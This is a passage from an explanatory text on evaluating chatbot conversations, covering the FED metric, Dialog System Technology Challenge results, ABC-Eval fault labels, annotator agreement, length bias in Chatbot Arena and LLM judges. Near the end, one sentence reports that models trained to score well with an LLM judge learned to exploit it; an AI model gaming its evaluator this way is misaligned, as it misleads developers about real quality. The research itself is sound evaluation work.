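Soon afterwards, Mehri and Eskenazi (2020), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT*, introduced FED, which scores a reply by what a user would probably say next. It relies on DialoGPT, a model trained on Reddit discussions. If $c$ is the conversation so far, $r$ the reply, $p_i$ a set of approving follow-ups and $n_i$ a set of disapproving ones,

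$$\text{score} = \sum_i \log P(p_i \mid c, r) - \sum_i \log P(n_i \mid c, r)$$

FED, for example, measures how interesting a reply is by comparing the probability of "Wow! Very interesting" with that of "That's really boring". If their logarithms are −12 and −15, the score is the difference, 3.

Mehri and Eskenazi tested FED on 124 conversations. Some were between a person and one of two chatbots, Google's Meena and the older Mitsuku, and the rest were between two people. FED's Spearman correlation with overall ratings was 0.21 for single replies and 0.44 for whole conversations. It did much better on topic depth, with a correlation of up to 0.52, than on consistency, with at most 0.12. Mehri and Eskenazi attribute the weak result on consistency to the fact that Reddit users rarely point out when someone has contradicted an earlier comment, so the model had little chance to learn to do so.

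Neither metric was as reliable on new data. *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (2022) reports Pearson correlations of 0.53 to 0.59 between two versions of FED and people's overall ratings, but −0.23 for USR. One version of FED had a correlation of −0.34 with how much fun people found the conversation. A developer can't assume that a metric validated on one set of chatbots will work on another.

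The Dialog System Technology Challenge, a regular competition for dialogue researchers, has tested metrics on newer chatbots. *Overview of Robust and Multilingual Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (Rodríguez-Cantelar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the eleventh edition. Its multilingual test had 4,839 turns from 277 conversations with chatbots, including ChatGPT, in English, Chinese and Spanish. Four teams submitted 16 entries. One team combined smaller language models with scores from ChatGPT, an early use of an LLM judge in the competition.

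The organisers' baseline averaged two numbers, the similarity of the reply to the message before it and the probability of the reply under a language model. A chatbot that repeated the user's message would get the highest possible similarity score. The organisers also report that agreement between the ratings of English-speaking crowd workers was almost random unless the workers came from a pool with experience of such tasks.

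According to *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (2025), 11 teams registered for the twelfth edition's evaluation track, but only two submitted metrics for whole conversations. The baseline had a higher average Spearman correlation with human ratings than either team's metric, although other methods were better on some individual qualities. Two entrants are too few to show much about how good a metric could be.

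### Counting faulty replies

Annotators can also count what goes wrong in a conversation, as they do in a translation. *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022) introduced a scheme for this called ABC-Eval. Forty-six students held 400 text conversations with four chatbots, 100 with each. Each conversation had about 30 messages, half of them from the chatbot. Trained crowd workers then answered yes-or-no questions to decide which of 16 labels for good, bad and neutral behaviour applied to each chatbot reply. The score for each label is the share of replies that received it.

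The chatbots often failed in ways that have no equivalent in translation. The ranges below are approximate.

| Fault | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Contradicts common sense, such as wishing someone a good trip when none is planned | 15–20% |
| Brings up something irrelevant | 10–20% |
| Ignores what the user just said | 10% |
| Misjudges the user's feelings | 5–15% |
| Contradicts itself, contradicts the user or repeats something | 5% |

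With 15 replies per conversation, a user would see two or three violations of common sense on average. The chatbots date from 2020 and 2021, so these rates don't describe current models, but the comparison of evaluation methods is more likely to remain useful.

Finch and colleagues got annotators to agree more by simplifying the task. In an early trial, annotators kept track of four to nine labels at once, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.18. After the researchers split the work into tasks with at most four labels, alpha rose to 0.49. Part of the rise came from a change of annotators, but among those with a graduate education alpha still rose from 0.39 to 0.50. In the final version, annotators also had to pass a test on practice conversations.

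Crowd workers rated the same conversations from 1 to 5 and also picked the better of two conversations. *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2023) reports alpha for both methods. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis* (Finch, Paek and Choi, 2023) reports how well two annotators matched on 1,634 replies, and alpha for the behaviour labels can be calculated from its figures. For yes-or-no labels with this much data, alpha is almost exactly the F1 for "yes" plus the F1 for "no", minus one.

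| Quality | Rating from 1 to 5 | Choice between two conversations | Corresponding behaviour labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional understanding | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.51 (empathetic), 0.44 (lacks empathy) |
| Relevance | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.57 (ignores the user), 0.46 (irrelevant) |
| Consistency | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.41 (contradicts itself), 0.44 (contradicts the user), 0.55 (repeats) |
| Informativeness | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.65 (wrong fact) |
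| Overall quality | 0.29 | 0.47 | – |

For every quality in the table, annotators agreed more when they labelled specific behaviour than when they gave ratings. For consistency and relevance, they agreed about as much when choosing between conversations as when labelling, but for the other two qualities they agreed much less. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because annotators labelled single replies but rated and compared whole conversations. Even on the labels, agreement was only moderate. When one annotator marked a reply as contradicting an earlier one, the other did so less than half the time.

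### Which faults matter to users

To find out which behaviours affect quality, Finch and colleagues used the labels to predict how the students had rated their own conversations. The best predictors were violations of common sense, emotional understanding, relevance and consistency. Together, the behaviour labels explained more of the variation in overall quality than ratings or comparisons of specific qualities did.

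Factual errors were a poor predictor, although they distinguished the chatbots better than any other label. In a test with 32 conversations per chatbot, the rate of wrong facts differed significantly for all six pairs of chatbots, while the overall rating from outside readers differed for only one. A label can therefore be precise and still measure something users don't notice or care about. Students chatting for a small reward had little reason to check facts, and someone asking for medical advice might judge the same error differently.

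Outside readers' ratings are also a limited substitute for ratings by the person who had the conversation. When crowd workers read students' conversations with chatbots, agreement between the two groups' overall ratings was low (alpha = 0.23), although their average ratings of the chatbots were more alike. Chatbot developers, however, saw larger differences between the chatbots than other people did. Finch and colleagues advise against using developers as raters when the aim is to learn what ordinary users think.

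Finch and colleagues still consider rating the whole conversation the quickest valid way to measure overall quality. It took about 3 minutes per conversation, while applying the final set of behaviour labels took 15.

### Two conversations with the same rate of faults

Suppose the owner of the runaway dog asks two chatbots for help, and each gives ten replies. Both chatbots ask for the dog's breed twice. The first also ignores a remark about the rain, while the second invents a report that a shelter across town has the dog. Both have two faulty replies out of ten, a rate of 20%, but the second chatbot's invented report sends the owner on a useless drive while the dog is still lost.

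Severity weights like those in MQM help with this, giving the first conversation 2 points and the second 6, but they don't help with the replies that follow an error. The second chatbot might go on to give the shelter's correct address, directions and opening hours. Annotators who judge each reply separately would find no fault with these replies, although the invented report has made them worthless.

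The rate doesn't reflect recovery either. In a third conversation, the chatbot might make the same claim about the shelter and withdraw it in the next reply, before the owner leaves the house. This conversation has the same rate and severity points as the second, but the owner loses nothing. Mehri and Eskenazi had people rate how well a chatbot recovered from its errors, and knew of no earlier evaluation that had done so. They found this rating contributed about as much to the overall impression as most of the other nine qualities they measured.

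Padding also lowers the rate, as it does with summaries, and in a conversation it wastes the user's time as well.

A conversation can also be bad without containing many identifiable faults. Before the main study, Finch and colleagues tried out CEM, a model designed to reply sympathetically. It told one user "I wish you the best of luck!", then "I am sure you will be fine!" and "I am so happy for you!" Students rated conversations with CEM 1.1 out of 5 on average, though any one of these replies might pass as kind. A label for repeated information might not apply to them, since the wording changes each time.

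Mehri and Eskenazi collected crowd workers' ratings of single replies and whole dialogues, both on a scale from 1 to 5. The ratings show how much judging replies one at a time can miss about the quality of the whole dialogue.

| Speaker | Single replies | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Mitsuku | 3.81 | 3.10 |
| Meena | 4.19 | 4.11 |
| Person | 3.85 | 4.60 |

Meena gave better individual replies than people did but was worse in conversation. A short answer that lets the other person continue may look dull when rated on its own. Averaging either ratings or faults over replies would have put the chatbot ahead of the human.

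### What preferences reward

An overall preference can take all of this into account, but it also reflects things a developer may not want to reward. Length is the best-known example. In Chatbot Arena, a model that writes longer answers may win votes for that alone. Organisers can estimate the effect by adding length to the statistical model that turns votes into strengths. If $a$ and $b$ are the strengths of models A and B, $d$ is the difference in length between their answers, and $g$ is the effect of length,

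$$P(\text{A wins}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-b+g\,d)}}$$

If the models are equally strong but A's longer answers make $g\,d$ equal to 0.4, A wins 60% of the votes. Without the length term, A would appear stronger.

The organisers of Chatbot Arena made such an adjustment in 2024 for length and for the number of headings, lists and bold phrases. Length had by far the largest effect. Some small models, including GPT-4o mini, had written long, heavily formatted answers and dropped in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1 model rose.

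The adjusted ranking may not be fairer. A longer answer may contain an explanation that the user needed, and a list may be easier to follow than a paragraph. The adjustment can't separate these benefits from a liking for long answers, so it may remove credit for real quality along with the bias. An experiment that varied length and formatting while keeping the content the same would better separate the benefits from the bias.

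Rating instructions can also favour longer answers. The eleventh Dialog System Technology Challenge included ratings for "content richness", and its definition of that quality mentions long sentences. LLM judges tend to favour longer answers too, according to *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026). Confident wording is another risk, since it made crowd workers overlook factual errors in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues.

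### Conversations with current models

Research on conversation from 2025 and 2026 mostly tests LLM judges rather than reference-based metrics, so there is little evidence on how BLEU or BERTScore would rank current chatbots over several turns. A fixed reference is also hard to use in a live conversation, because each reply changes what the user says next, and after a few messages the reference may no longer fit the user's question.

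Researchers have also used language models to count faults. When Finch and colleagues tried GPT-3.5 on the ABC-Eval labels in 2023, applying one label to one conversation cost about 2 cents, compared with 29 cents to $1.96 for people, but the model was much less reliable. Its F1 for wrong facts was 41%, compared with 68% between two people. It marked 696 replies as ignoring the user, while people marked about 170. In one conversation, a user mentioned a younger brother and the chatbot then asked which of the two was older, but GPT-3.5 did not mark the question as a repetition.

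*MEDAL* (2025) used GPT-4.1 to apply some of the same labels to newer chatbots in several languages. False statements were the fault that even the stronger chatbots struggled with. GPT-4.1's labelling mistakes affect these results, and factual claims are hard to judge without looking them up.

How well LLM judges agree with people depends on what they are judging. *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (2026) reports very high correlations between human and LLM ratings of conversations in which the chatbot plays a character. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), however, the best judge tested, Claude Opus 4.5, had correlations with people of only 0.34 on a speaker's intention and 0.35 on style, even after extensive work on the prompt. The researchers also found that models trained to score well with an LLM judge learned to exploit it.

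Usefulness is easier to check when the user wants something specific done. *ToolTurns* (2026) tests models on using software tools over several turns, with clarifications and follow-up requests. Its LLM judge agreed with people more closely on whether the task was done (Cohen's kappa of 0.68) than on five aspects of dialogue quality (0.53). Like alpha, kappa measures agreement beyond chance.

The two kinds of score ranked the models very differently, with a correlation of 0.23. Every model completed fewer than two in five conversations and did worse on follow-up requests than on the first one. That decline fits earlier research, described in *RankJudge* (2026), in which models that do well on single questions become less reliable as a conversation goes on. A conversation can be pleasant, relevant and consistent and still end without the flight booked, so rating its quality or counting bad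 replies can't replace checking the booking.
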